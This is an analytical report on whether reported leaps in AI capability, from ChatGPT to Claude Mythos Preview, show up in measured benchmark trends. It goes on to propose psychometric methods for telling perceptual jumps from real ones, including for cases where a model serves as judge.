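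The models did much better than the last column predicts because their errors were concentrated on certain questions. The formula pⁿ therefore overstates how quickly consistency falls, and it could do the same for long answers if their errors cluster. Kelly and colleagues attribute about half of the lost consistency to questions a model got wrong every time, and the rest to questions it got right only sometimes. But failure on one variation only weakly predicted failure on the others. So a user who has seen a model solve one problem can't safely skip checking a very similar one.

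These figures probably overstate how often models fail at everyday tasks, because the study included only questions that at least one model had got wrong. People working without tools also made mistakes, answering 90.8 percent of the original questions (one per group) correctly. Nobody measured how consistent people were over repeated tries.

A test that gives credit only when all 16 answers are right is as strict as one that requires an exact match on a long answer. Whether such a rule makes progress look more sudden than it is depends on what people need. Fifteen right answers to 16 separate questions are nearly as useful as 16. But one wrong step can ruin a 16-step automated process, so the value of a model for that process really does jump when it gets every step right.

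An evaluator can test for a usefulness threshold by timing whole jobs, including checking and fixing the output, with the old and the new model. If the time saved jumps while accuracy barely changes, the job has a usefulness threshold. The evaluator can also keep the model fixed and make checking easier, for example with software that automatically tests the model's code. If people then start using a model they had dismissed as useless, its answers didn't have to improve, or seem to improve, for it to become worth using.

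## Which famous jumps hold up when measured?

Two of the six episodes below were real changes in AI progress. Reasoning models sped up progress from 2024, while many commentators thought it had stalled. Claude Mythos Preview put Anthropic about five months ahead of its own trend in April 2026. The other four episodes are the launch of ChatGPT, the cool receptions of GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, and the coding agents of winter 2025–26. In those, measured progress was close to its trend or had come months before the public noticed.

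Most of the evidence comes from Epoch AI's capability index. Epoch AI warns that the index overrates models that developers have optimized for particular tests. Blind comparisons, in which people judge answers without knowing which model wrote them, better show what people can perceive, but this report has them only for GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

### ChatGPT, November 2022

A few months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski wrote that "a threshold was reached" and compared the chatbot to an alien that had appeared and could talk to us. Veteran AI researchers and ordinary people were just as astonished, according to The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*.

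The largest measured gain came eight months before ChatGPT's launch. In the data behind Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, OpenAI's InstructGPT, from January 2022, scores 104.6. GPT-3.5, the model family that ChatGPT ran on, dates from March 2022 and scores 118.6. The size of this gain is very uncertain because the confidence intervals (80 to 112 and 104 to 122) overlap.

Obsolete argues that GPT-4, released in March 2023, was perhaps more significant to industry insiders than ChatGPT. Insiders had found GPT-3.5 useful mainly as a proof of concept, whereas companies such as Duolingo and Morgan Stanley built GPT-4 into their products. Yet GPT-4 scored only 7 points more than GPT-3.5, half the gain of early 2022. The public and insiders picked different breakthroughs, as people with different standards would, and neither picked the release with the largest gain.

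The best explanation for the public's astonishment is that ChatGPT gave millions of people their first conversation with a language model. But OpenAI had also trained ChatGPT for conversation, and the index has no separate score for that version. Without a blind comparison between ChatGPT and the GPT-3.5 that developers already had, we can't tell how much of the astonishment came from better answers.

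### The "wall" of late 2024

In November 2024 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, suggested that making models larger no longer brought proportional gains. Many articles then declared that AI had hit a wall. In the TIME article *Why AI Progress Is Increasingly Invisible*, the journalist Garrison Lovely (2025) replied that ordinary users couldn't see the progress. His main example was SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models fix real problems in open-source software. He reported that the top score rose from 4.4 percent to about 72 percent in a year. Meanwhile, people still came across chatbots that couldn't count the Rs in "strawberry".

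Lovely was right about the pace. Epoch AI tested for a break in trend and found that its index began to rise 90 percent faster in April 2024 and that time horizons began to grow 40 percent faster in October. The size and date of the change differ between the two measures, but both show a speed-up at roughly the time reasoning models appeared. In a later analysis, Epoch AI found a recent pace of 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning.

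It took more than one release to establish the change. In September 2024 OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the first reasoning models, scored 136.6, which was 4 points above the trend for ordinary models. Epoch AI's estimate gave the next record-setting ordinary model a 90% chance of scoring between about 127 and 138, so o1-mini was still within the expected range. A score clearly above the range came only in December, when o1 scored 142.7 and the range was 129 to 139.

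Someone who used OpenAI's GPT-4o throughout this period had good reason to think that AI had stalled. The model they used had hardly improved, so they weren't failing to perceive an improvement. Between May and November 2024, GPT-4o's score rose by 0.6 points, while the best score of any model rose by almost 8. The public couldn't try o3, the model that scored 72 percent on SWE-bench Verified, until April 2025.

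A stronger version of Lovely's claim would be that even people who use the best models can't see progress, because their everyday questions are too easy to reveal it. That is plausible, but Lovely's evidence is test scores, and only a blind trial on people's own questions could confirm the claim. Some differences may also be too small for anyone to establish. In the summer of 2026, Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol all scored between 161 and 162.5 on the index. Their confidence intervals overlapped, so the index can't confirm that a user who couldn't tell them apart was missing a real difference.

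### GPT-4.5, February 2025

GPT-4.5 was a very large model without reasoning training. Willison reports in *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5* that Andrej Karpathy, formerly head of AI at Tesla, noted its improvements were limited for a tenfold increase in training compute. A commenter on Zvi's *On GPT-4.5* wrote that a large jump over the original GPT-4 would have been noticeable, and that this one was not.

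Karpathy also ran a public poll in which people chose between two answers to each of five humorous prompts, one by GPT-4.5 and one by an earlier GPT-4 model. GPT-4.5 won only one of the five, according to TBPN Digest's *GPT-4.5 reviewed* (2025). Blockchain News' *Comparative Analysis of User Preferences Between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5* (2025) gives GPT-4.5's share of the vote on the first three prompts as 56, 43 and 35 percent. Karpathy preferred GPT-4.5 every time. He attributed the difference to "high taste", meaning that he noticed punchier jokes and cleverer rhymes that casual voters missed.

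Poor perception can't explain a 65 to 35 vote against GPT-4.5, since many people must have noticed a difference and preferred the other answer. They may have had worse taste than Karpathy, or a different sense of humour. Karpathy organized the vote, so he may also have known which model wrote which answer.

OpenAI's own testers, by contrast, preferred GPT-4.5 to GPT-4o on 56.8, 63.2 and 57.0 percent of queries in three categories, according to *Introducing GPT-4.5*. Those shares correspond to Elo gaps of 48, 94 and 49 points, or between a quarter and half of one just noticeable difference.

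The poll doesn't contradict the testers, because it used only five prompts. If GPT-4.5 had a 57 percent chance of winning each prompt, it would lose at least four of the five about 11 percent of the time. If it had a 75 percent chance, it would do so less than 2 percent of the time. The poll is therefore reasonable evidence against an obvious improvement in humour, but not against a slight one. More voters would hardly have helped, since everyone judged the same five pairs of answers.

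GPT-4.5 scored 137.6 on Epoch AI's index, 8 points more than the latest GPT-4o and 2 points above the trend for models without reasoning. That was a normal advance for a model of its kind. But o1, a reasoning model, had scored 142.7 two months earlier, so people who used reasoning models for difficult work had already seen better. The index doesn't measure humour or style, which OpenAI and Karpathy presented as strengths of GPT-4.5. The evidence isn't enough to tell whether the model improved subtly in those areas or not at all.

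### GPT-5, August 2025

OpenAI presented GPT-5 as a significant step towards human-level AI. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes how complaints filled ChatGPT's Reddit forum almost at once. Many were about changes to the product. OpenAI had withdrawn older models that people preferred, and software now chose which version of GPT-5 answered each question. These users had noticed a change and disliked it.

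GPT-5 did better in blind comparisons than its reputation suggested. An anonymous developer built a website where visitors chose between answers from GPT-4o and from GPT-5 without its reasoning mode. A slight majority of those who posted their results preferred GPT-5, according to VentureBeat's *This website lets you blind-test GPT-5 vs. GPT-4o*. People who post results online aren't a representative sample, but GPT-5 also led LMArena's text leaderboard at the model's launch, according to *AISN #61*.

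GPT-5 scored 150.0 on Epoch AI's index, almost exactly on the trend line at 150.1. At the time, the forecaster Peter Wildeford noted in *GPT-5* that progress on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was also in line with the trend, and that the model failed to beat its rival Grok 4 on two reasoning tests.

How large the step was for a given user depended on what that person had used before:

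| Previous model | Its score | Gain with GPT-5 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | 129.4 | 20.6 |
| GPT-4.5 | 137.6 | 12.4 |
| o1 | 142.7 | 7.3 |
| o3 | 147.1 | 2.9 |
| o3-pro | 147.5 | 2.5 |

Users who moved from o3 to GPT-5 gained about two and a half months of progress at the usual pace, which they could easily have missed. Former GPT-4o users could have gained as much as a year and a half, but only when GPT-5 reasoned before answering, because the index score is for the reasoning model. *AISN #61* describes GPT-5's fast model, which answered simpler questions, as an improved GPT-4o, so someone who asked only simple questions may have seen little of the gain.

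People had also expected more from GPT-5. According to *Slaughterhouse GPT-5* (2025), many thought it would appear in 2024, but OpenAI released a series of smaller updates instead. On the index, the frontier was rising in smaller steps but faster than it had before reasoning models, which doesn't support the article's conclusion that AI had moved from giant leaps to incremental gains.

Epoch AI's comparison of GPT-5's gains with GPT-4's is weaker evidence than it looks. Epoch chose well-known tests on which the previous model had struggled, to capture the progress people perceived at the time. A new model has plenty of room to improve on such tests, so large gains were likely in both periods. But for some tests, Epoch had no results from the original GPT-4 and used a later version, which understates GPT-5's gain. The time horizons mentioned earlier are better evidence because they put models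 from all three generations on one scale.

The best explanation for GPT-5's reception is therefore a combination of small steps, high expectations and unwelcome product changes. How much each contributed is unknown, because nobody asked people to judge the same answers with and without the name GPT-5.

### Coding agents, winter 2025–26

Karpathy wrote in February 2026 that coding agents (models that write, run and fix programs by themselves) "basically didn't work before December and basically work since", as quoted by Willison (2026). He had been a sceptic as recently as October. He also said agents had crossed "some kind of threshold of coherence", according to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes mostly in English*. In *An AI Odyssey, Part 4*, on John D. Cook's blog, another programmer estimated that agents had gone from helping with 20 percent of his coding effort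 in August to about 60 percent, but he noticed two improvements, one in the summer and one in the winter.

The index shows no break in the long-term trend, but it does show a pause followed by a burst:

| Date | New record holder | Score | Trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 7, 2025 | GPT-5 | 150.0 | 150.1 |
| October 7, 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 150.3 | 152.4 |
| November 18, 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 153.1 | 154.1 |
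| December 11, 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 155.1 | 155.0 |
| February 5, 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex | 156.2 | 157.1 |

The record rose by only 0.3 points in the three months after GPT-5 came out, then by almost 5 points in just over three weeks, from November 18 to December 11. People who remembered December as a leap were partly right about the timing, though the rise only brought the record back to its trend line. The confidence intervals on single scores are 3 or 4 points wide, so some of the unevenness may be noise. Many programmers also used Claude Opus 4.5, which set no record.

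Time horizons give a little more support for a real speed-up in coding. METR, a research group that tests AI models, put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at nearly 5 hours. *Over eight months of progress in two* gives roughly 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which was released about ten weeks later. At the essay's trend of one doubling every three months, the time horizon would have reached only 8 to 9 hours. Two models are too few to establish a faster pace. Anthropic also cautions, in a passage that Ftrain reproduces, that METR's tests use an idealized setting where no human interrupts the work and mistakes have no real consequences.

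A usefulness threshold fits these reports best. Karpathy praised the agents for getting through long tasks, and he could now take on projects that previously wouldn't have been worth the effort. A modest gain in reliability can have that effect on long jobs. But Karpathy and the other programmers knew which models they were using and had months to learn how to use them. To separate these causes, someone would have to give the same jobs to the autumn and winter agents and have programmers judge the results blind.

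### Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026

Anthropic considered Claude Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release because of its ability to attack software, and offered it only to selected organizations. Sceptics objected that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which anyone could use, did equally well on many security tests.

In the system card for the model, a report on its abilities and risks, Anthropic tested for a break in trend. The company built its own version of Epoch AI's index, mostly from internal tests. It fitted one straight line to the scores of its record-setting models before a chosen breakpoint and another to those after it, then divided the later slope by the earlier one. The answer depended heavily on the breakpoint, as *Over eight months of progress in two* sets out:

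| Breakpoint | Earlier slope (points a year) | Later slope (points a year) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

With the second breakpoint, the later slope depends on a single gain over two months. If Anthropic had announced the model two months later, that slope would have been roughly half as steep, so the ratio depends as much on the release date as on the model.

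The distance above the old trend line is a steadier measure. Anthropic later calculated that Mythos Preview lay 5.8 points above a line that rose by 13.6 points a year:

5.8 / 13.6 = 0.43 years

That is a discontinuity of about five months, while AI Impacts requires ten years for a moderate one. Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released nine days after announcing Mythos Preview, was only 1.0 point above the line.

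Even five months is uncertain, because few tests were hard enough for the model. The index relies on item response theory, a method that places models and tests on the same scale. In a simple version,

expected score = 1/(1 + e^(−(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability and D is the test's difficulty. When C equals D, one more unit of capability raises the score from 50 to 73 percent. When the model is already four units above the test, one more unit raises it only from 98.2 to 99.3 percent. Small errors in such high scores therefore become large errors in estimated capability.

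Anthropic concluded from its next models' scores that Mythos Preview had shifted the trend upward once without making later progress faster. Claude Mythos 5 scored 159.5, Claude Opus 5 scored 160.7 and Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 162.0. All three were above the old trend line by a similar margin, whereas a lasting speed-up would have kept widening the gap.

The company says the gain came from human research rather than help from AI, but keeps the details secret. Zvi, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, attributes the gain to the model's greater size. Both explanations could be true, and outsiders can't check either.

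Outside researchers confirmed a jump in one skill, cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen security tests into an index and found Mythos Preview 7 months ahead of the trend, with a 90 percent interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was 3 months ahead. Sceptics had seen no difference between the two models, partly because some testers had used an early, weaker version of Mythos Preview, and partly because both models scored near the maximum on several tests, which left little room for the real gap to show.

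Most of those tests measured how well a model can exploit a known weakness in software. The evidence that Mythos Preview was much better at finding new weaknesses is less clear. Reports of serious weaknesses at 21 organizations rose to 142 percent above the 2025 average in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use, and older models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. In curl, a heavily checked program, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

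The public could first try a model of this class in June 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code at Anthropic, is quoted by Zvi as calling it the biggest step up in the company's models since Opus 4.5. On Epoch AI's index, Fable 5 scored 4.8 points higher than Claude Opus 4.8, released twelve days earlier, but only 0.8 points higher than the previous record, held by OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro. People who used only Anthropic's models could therefore experience a leap even though the industry's top score barely rose.

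### The six episodes compared

| Episode | Blind human evidence | Measured progress | Best-supported cause | Still undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT seemed to be a leap | None known | Largest gain came eight months earlier | First public access | How much its training for conversation added |
| AI seemed to hit a wall in late 2024 | None known | Sped up | Many people used models that had barely improved | Whether everyday questions would have revealed the gain |
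| GPT-4.5 seemed little better | Lost four of five prompts in a small poll | Slightly above trend for models without reasoning | A gain too small to notice in single answers | Whether its humour and style improved |
| GPT-5 disappointed | Slight preference over GPT-4o; first on LMArena | On trend | Small steps, high expectations and product changes | How much each contributed |
| Coding agents suddenly worked | None known | On trend after a pause; time horizons perhaps faster | A usefulness threshold | Whether coding ability itself jumped |
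| Claude Mythos Preview seemed to be a leap | None known | About 5 months ahead of Anthropic's trend, 7 in security | A real, one-time gain | Whether size or new research caused it |

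## How can an evaluator separate a perceptual jump from a real one?

An evaluator can separate a perceptual jump from a real one by saving the models' answers, scoring them automatically, and then showing the same answers to different human judges. If the jump is perceptual, the automatic score rises evenly from model to model, and different judges see the jump at different models. If the jump is real, the automatic score jumps too, and different judges see the jump at the same model.

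The seven steps below put this into practice. The full sequence is a proposal that combines methods researchers have mostly used separately, on images or on questions with known answers.

### 1. Score the answers without a judge

The evaluator needs one measurement that doesn't depend on anyone's judgment, because every later step does. It could be the share of automatic tests that a program passes, or the share of steps in a math answer that match a known solution. The score should give partial credit, because an all-or-nothing rule can itself create a jump. The evaluator should also choose the scale before looking at the judges' verdicts. Otherwise it is easy to pick one that makes progress look even or sudden.

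Perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen, is a much more general candidate. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that AI companies should adopt it as a shared yardstick. It comes from the model's loss:

perplexity = e^(average loss)

A perplexity of 4 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Measuring perplexity doesn't require anyone to judge an answer or draw a cutoff between right and wrong.

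Even so, perplexity doesn't always fall smoothly. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures for 13 models, measured on code kept out of training. The logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. A human threshold can't explain this bend, because perplexity is calculated without human judgment, but the bend could be an artifact of the measurement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts that it is, but notes that OpenAI admits it used only a small amount of text.

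The main weakness of perplexity is that it describes the raw model. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches a model to solve problems and act as an assistant. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports the figures Kaplan used, which combine OpenAI's losses with Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index:

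| Model | Loss (lower is better) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

An evaluator who relied on perplexity would conclude that people had imagined the difference between GPT-4o and o3, a gain of 22 points on Epoch AI's index. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. The same evaluator would have missed almost three years of progress, since Mowshowitz finds little difference in perplexity between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which are 27 points apart on the index. The two measures also show progress speeding up at different times, with the index rising faster from 2024 and the perplexity of OpenAI's models falling faster from 2026.

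Lower perplexity doesn't guarantee more right answers either, as *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves. Suppose two models answer ten yes-or-no questions. Model A gives the right answer a probability of 99 percent on nine questions and 0.1 percent on the tenth. Model B gives it 90 percent on eight questions and 40 percent on the other two. Model A gets nine right and model B eight, but A's perplexity is 2.0 and B's is 1.3, because A was very confident in its one error and B was hesitant in both of its errors. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme case of a model that never writes the letter Z. It could be very capable, yet its perplexity would be infinite.

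Perplexity is therefore most useful for comparing checkpoints of one model during the first stage of training. Models from different companies are harder to compare, because each company measures perplexity on its own text and in its own units. For released models, it is better to score their answers or use a measure of finished models such as Epoch AI's index. Faisal reports that Kaplan also favours a score of that kind, alongside other tests.

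### 2. Collect a verdict and a choice

Each judge should first read single answers and say whether each one is acceptable, then read pairs of answers to the same question and pick the better one. Only the verdicts on single answers depend on the judge's standard for what is acceptable. If acceptance leaps between two models, but judges pick the newer model about equally often in every pair of successive models, the leap came from that standard. An evaluator needs the verdicts to detect the leap that users report and the paired choices to tell whether the standard caused it. The verdicts should come first, because an answer can seem worse once the judge has seen a better one.

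Work on video calls shows how much the form of the question matters. Naderi and Cutler (2025), in *Comparative Study of Subjective Video Quality Assessment Test Methods in Crowdsourcing*, had people rate the same clips in two ways. One group rated each clip alone, from bad to excellent, with the originals hidden among the clips. The other compared each clip with its original, from much worse to much better. The researchers then checked both sets of ratings against a direct choice between clips for five pairs. For good-quality originals, the comparison ratings agreed with the direct choice on all five pairs, and the single ratings agreed on only two. For fair-quality originals, the comparison ratings agreed on three pairs and the single ratings on one.

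The two methods also disagreed about when the video stopped improving. For good-quality originals at the higher resolution, quality levelled off at about 8,000 kilobits per second according to the single ratings and 4,900 according to the comparisons. At the lower resolution, the figures were 2,700 for the single ratings and 4,600 for the comparisons. So the point at which progress seems to end can depend on the question raters are asked. Single ratings were about twice as fast and cheap to collect, which is one reason evaluators might be tempted to skip the comparisons.

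Judges must not know which model wrote an answer, since a famous name can raise or lower expectations. Removing the name may not be enough, because many models have a recognizable style. After the judging, the evaluator can ask judges to guess which model wrote each answer. If they guess better than chance, expectations may have influenced their verdicts. Including the same frozen reference in every session will show whether the judges' standards have drifted. Lee's rule gives the number of choices needed to detect a small difference.

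### 3. Fill the gap between the models

An evaluator who compares only an old model and a new one can't tell a steep response curve from a break. Intermediate points can separate the two, ideally other releases or training checkpoints scored and judged in the same way. If the score rises evenly while acceptance climbs quickly through middling values, the judge's curve is merely steep. If the score itself jumps between closely spaced checkpoints, the model changed abruptly.

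Outsiders seldom have checkpoints, but they can mix outputs from the old and new models in known proportions. Watson and Kreslake did this with video by blending an original with its compressed copy. Two essays can't be blended this way, but the evaluator can give a judge nine answers, some from each model, and ask whether their source is good enough to use. Each time a new answer replaces an old one, the set improves by the same amount on average, so any unevenness in the verdicts must come from the judge.

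The user accepts 6.7 percent of answers from the second of the six invented models and 93.3 percent from the fifth. The user calls a set of nine answers usable if at least five are acceptable.

| New answers among the nine | Acceptable answers, on average | Chance of the verdict "usable" (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | under 0.1 |
| 3 | 3.2 | 5 |
| 4 | 4.1 | 23 |
| 5 | 4.9 | 77 |
| 6 | 5.8 | 95 |
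| 9 | 8.4 | over 99.9 |

Going from four new answers to five raises the chance of a good verdict by 54 points, although it adds no more acceptable answers than any other replacement. A judge who responds like this to mixtures will probably report a leap somewhere in a series of real models, even if the models improve evenly. A leap between two neighbouring releases is better evidence that they differ a lot if it is reported by a judge whose verdicts rise gradually across the mixtures.

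Because a mixture contains good answers and bad ones but none of medium quality, it can calibrate people's judgments of a whole model but not of a single answer.

### 4. Fit a curve to each judge

The evaluator can now plot each judge's verdicts against the score from step 1 and fit a psychometric function:

P(accept) = γ + (1 − γ − λ)Φ((q − r)/σ)

Here q is the score, r is the judge's standard, σ is the judge's noise, and λ is the judge's lapse rate. In a yes-or-no task, γ is the share of hopeless answers that the judge accepts. Leaving out λ can make a steep curve look shallow, as in Wichmann and Hill's example.

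Fitting one curve to all the judges' verdicts causes a similar error, because differences between their standards flatten the pooled curve. If each judge's noise is 2 points on the objective test and the standards vary with a standard deviation of 6 points, the pooled curve will be more than three times too shallow. The evaluator might conclude that people respond too gradually for a threshold to explain the jump, even though every judge responds steeply. If each judge gave too few verdicts to fit a separate curve, the evaluator can use a multilevel model, which estimates each judge's standard and noise but assumes that the judges resemble one another.

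An evaluator can test this by fitting the curves to every model except the one that seemed to be a breakthrough, then predicting what share of that model's answers each judge will accept. For a judge with a standard of 60, a noise of 2 and no lapses, the prediction for a model that scores 63 is Φ(1.5), or 93 percent. If the judge accepts about that share, the score and the curve together explain the leap. A much higher acceptance rate would suggest that the model improved in some way that the score doesn't measure, such as tone.

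### 5. Measure how large the differences look

When two answers differ greatly in quality, asking people to choose the better one reveals little about the size of the gap. If a gap of one just noticeable difference (JND) gives 75 percent correct choices, a gap of 3 JNDs gives 98 percent and a gap of 5 gives 99.96 percent. A few hundred choices can't distinguish a gap of 5 from a gap of 10.

Difference scaling, a method that Laurence Maloney and Joong Nam Yang introduced in 2003, gets around this by asking about the gaps. The judge sees two pairs of items, (a, b) and (c, d), and says which pair differs more. The method assumes that the judge picks the second pair when

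(ψ_d − ψ_c) − (ψ_b − ψ_a) + ε > 0

where ψ is the perceived quality of an item and ε is random noise. The evaluator sets the worst item to 0 and the best to 1. A computer then finds the values of ψ for the other items that make the judge's actual choices most probable. If the judge picks (a, b) about as often as (c, d), for example, the two gaps come out about equal. The result is a scale on which equal intervals look equally large to that judge.

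Triplet comparisons need one item fewer. In *Subjective Image Quality Assessment with Boosted Triplet Comparisons* (Men, Lin and colleagues, 2021), people saw three versions of a picture and said which of the outer two differed more from the middle one. The researchers collected more than 1.7 million answers and converted them to a scale in JNDs, using Thurstone's assumption that impressions are normally distributed. They also cite evidence that people can't reliably judge differences above about 1.5 JNDs. If this holds for text, the evaluator should build the scale mainly from models that are close together.

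Combined with the objective score, the scale reveals where a leap in acceptance arose:

| Objective score | Perceived quality | Share accepted | Likely source of the leap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises evenly | Rises evenly | Leaps | The judge's standard |
| Rises evenly | Leaps | Leaps | Perception itself |
| Leaps | Leaps | Leaps | The models |

Without this step, an evaluator couldn't tell a user whose standard was met from one who really saw the new answers as far better. The two cases need different explanations, even though the models improved evenly in both.

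Both methods come from vision research, and they are slow to use with text. Six models can form 15 sets of four. If each answer is 500 words long and a judge reads 250 words a minute, reading all 15 sets once takes two hours. Judges may find it hard to say which of two pairs of essays differs more in quality when the essays also differ in tone and content.

### 6. Change the judge

The most direct test is to compare groups of judges with different standards, because the timing of a perceptual jump depends on the judge's standard. If one group's standard is 7 points higher than another's on Epoch AI's index, and progress continues at 14 points a year, the stricter group should report the breakthrough half a year later. If capability itself jumped, both groups should report the breakthrough at the same release.

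An evaluator can vary the standard by using expert judges or by giving judges more reading time, since a judge who has time to check an answer may find faults that a quick reading missed. Harder questions can have the same effect, because they make every model's answers worse, so it takes a later model to satisfy the same judge. But harder questions may also test a different skill, in which one model really did jump, so the evaluator should run the objective test on those answers too.

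The test can mistake a perceptual jump for a real one, or miss a real one. If experts and novices share a standard, a perceptual jump will appear at the same model for both groups. The fitted curves from step 4 show whether their standards differ. If the experts reject nearly everything from both models, they will report no jump even where there was a real one, and only their pairwise choices will show it. A jump that moves when the job changes but the judges stay the same suggests a usefulness threshold.

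### 7. Plant flaws of known size

An evaluator can take a set of good answers and plant errors of known size in some of them, because the natural differences between two models' answers have no agreed size. For example, one figure in a cost estimate could be wrong by 1, 3, 10 or 30 percent. The evaluator can then compare the smallest error a judge reliably catches with the errors the models actually make. If successive models' errors shrink steadily from 12 percent to 8 and then 4, and the judge catches only errors above 6 percent, the third model will seem to have stopped making mistakes.

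Yang and Wang (2026), in *Calculation and Rejection Diverge in Language Models Tested at Known Mechanical Limits*, used this design on 12 language models in October 2026. They gave the models engineering problems about steel beams and spinning disks. Some were impossible, because the load would collapse the beam or the speed would burst the disk. The size of each flaw was

m = d/c − 1

where c is the true limit and d is the load or speed in the problem, so a load 10 percent above the limit gives m = 0.10. Other problems, which the researchers call valid twins, lay just as far below the limit and had a solution. A model that rejected an impossible design got credit, and one that rejected a valid design raised a false alarm. In separate questions, the researchers asked for the limit alone, to find out how precisely each model could calculate it.

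Claude Opus 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash each rejected at most 2 of 20 overloaded beams, and they accepted some loaded 10 to 30 percent above their collapse load. Lack of precision doesn't explain these misses, because no model's median error in calculating a limit was above 0.014 percent, about 700 times smaller than a 10 percent overload. In a follow-up with new designs, Opus 5 accepted 21 of 40 impossible designs when asked for a full answer, but rejected all 40, with no false alarms, when asked only whether the design was feasible.

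Results on valid designs are as important as results on impossible ones, because a model can reject more impossible designs just by rejecting more designs overall. In the main experiment, GPT-6-Luna was more inclined to reject, but Opus 5 was better at telling impossible designs from valid ones. Luna rejected 29 of 38 impossible designs and 18 of 38 valid ones, while Opus 5 rejected 10 impossible designs and no valid ones. Opus 5's sensitivity (d′) is about 1.6, compared with 0.8 for Luna, if we count Opus 5's zero false alarms as half of one so that d′ can be calculated.

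A change in instructions can shift a model's inclination to reject designs. In one version, the researchers told the models they would gain one point for a right answer, lose nine for a wrong one, and score zero for declining to answer. Opus 4.8 went from rejecting 5 of 18 impossible disks to rejecting all 18, with no false alarms, but Claude Haiku 5.5 began to reject 16 of 20 valid beams. An evaluator who tested only impossible designs would have counted both changes as improvements.

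One model, Claude Fable 5.1, showed a sharp step. It rejected none of six beams overloaded by 0.03 percent and all six overloaded by 0.1 percent. With six beams per level, the true rejection rates could be as high as 39 percent at the lower level and as low as 61 percent at the higher one, so the underlying curve could be smooth but steep. Fable 5.1 also missed some larger flaws in other sets, and Yang and Wang don't treat the step as a general threshold.

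The same design would work with people. The evaluator would ask judges for an overall verdict on each answer, and separately ask them to check the figure that might be wrong. A judge who finds the error only in the second task can perceive it, but doesn't look for it or doesn't mind it when reading normally. If this judge later complains that a model has become unreliable, it might be only because the judge has started checking.

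### When the judge is a model

Language models now do much of the judging because they are cheap and can rate the same answers repeatedly. A model judge whose parameters and instructions stay the same also avoids the drift found in human voters. But a model judge cannot replace the objective score in step 1, because it has its own response curve.

Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, describe this curve with the formula

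P(rating of at least k) = 1/(1 + e^(−α(θ − β_k)))

where θ is the quality of the answer, β_k is the judge's threshold for the rating k, and α is the judge's discrimination, which sets how steep the curve is. Suppose quality rises by one unit, from half a unit below a threshold to half a unit above it. If α is 1, the chance of the higher rating rises from 38 to 62 percent. If α is 4, it rises from 12 to 88 percent. The second judge would report a leap where the first saw modest progress.

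Before comparing a model judge with people, Choi and colleagues check that its curve is stable. They add typing errors or line breaks to the judge's instructions, or replace words with synonyms, and fit a new curve each time. If such trivial changes alter the ratings much, a jump between two models could come from the wording of the instructions. For judges that pass, the researchers measure the difference in quality between the lowest-rated and highest-rated answers, and compare this range with the range for human judges. A model judge with a narrower range goes from its worst rating to its best over a smaller improvement, so it will tend to exaggerate jumps.

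Judges with different curves also cause trouble when an evaluator pools their votes. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, give each judge a discrimination γ of its own in the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + e^(−γ(s_A − s_B)))

Here, s is a model's quality on a logarithmic scale. Suppose two judges, one with γ = 2 and one with γ = 0.5, cast equal numbers of votes. The better of two models gets 75 percent of the pooled votes if the models are one unit apart, and 86 percent if they are two units apart. Somebody who assumed that both judges had γ = 1 would calculate gaps of 1.1 and 1.8 units, so the larger gap would seem only 1.6 times the smaller one instead of twice as large.

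More votes don't help. In simulations by Xu and colleagues, the confidence intervals from the ordinary formula shrank around the wrong values as votes accumulated, so they contained the true values less often. With a γ estimated for each judge, the intervals contained the true values about 95 percent of the time, as they should. But a high γ means only that a judge's votes fit the overall ranking closely. If most judges prefer long answers, the judge with the strongest preference for length could get the highest γ.

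In Yang and Wang's results, Opus 5 recognized impossible designs when that was its only task but accepted many of them when it had to produce a full answer. Anyone who uses a model as a judge should therefore ask directly about the fault that matters and test the exact wording of the question on answers with planted flaws.

### A worked example

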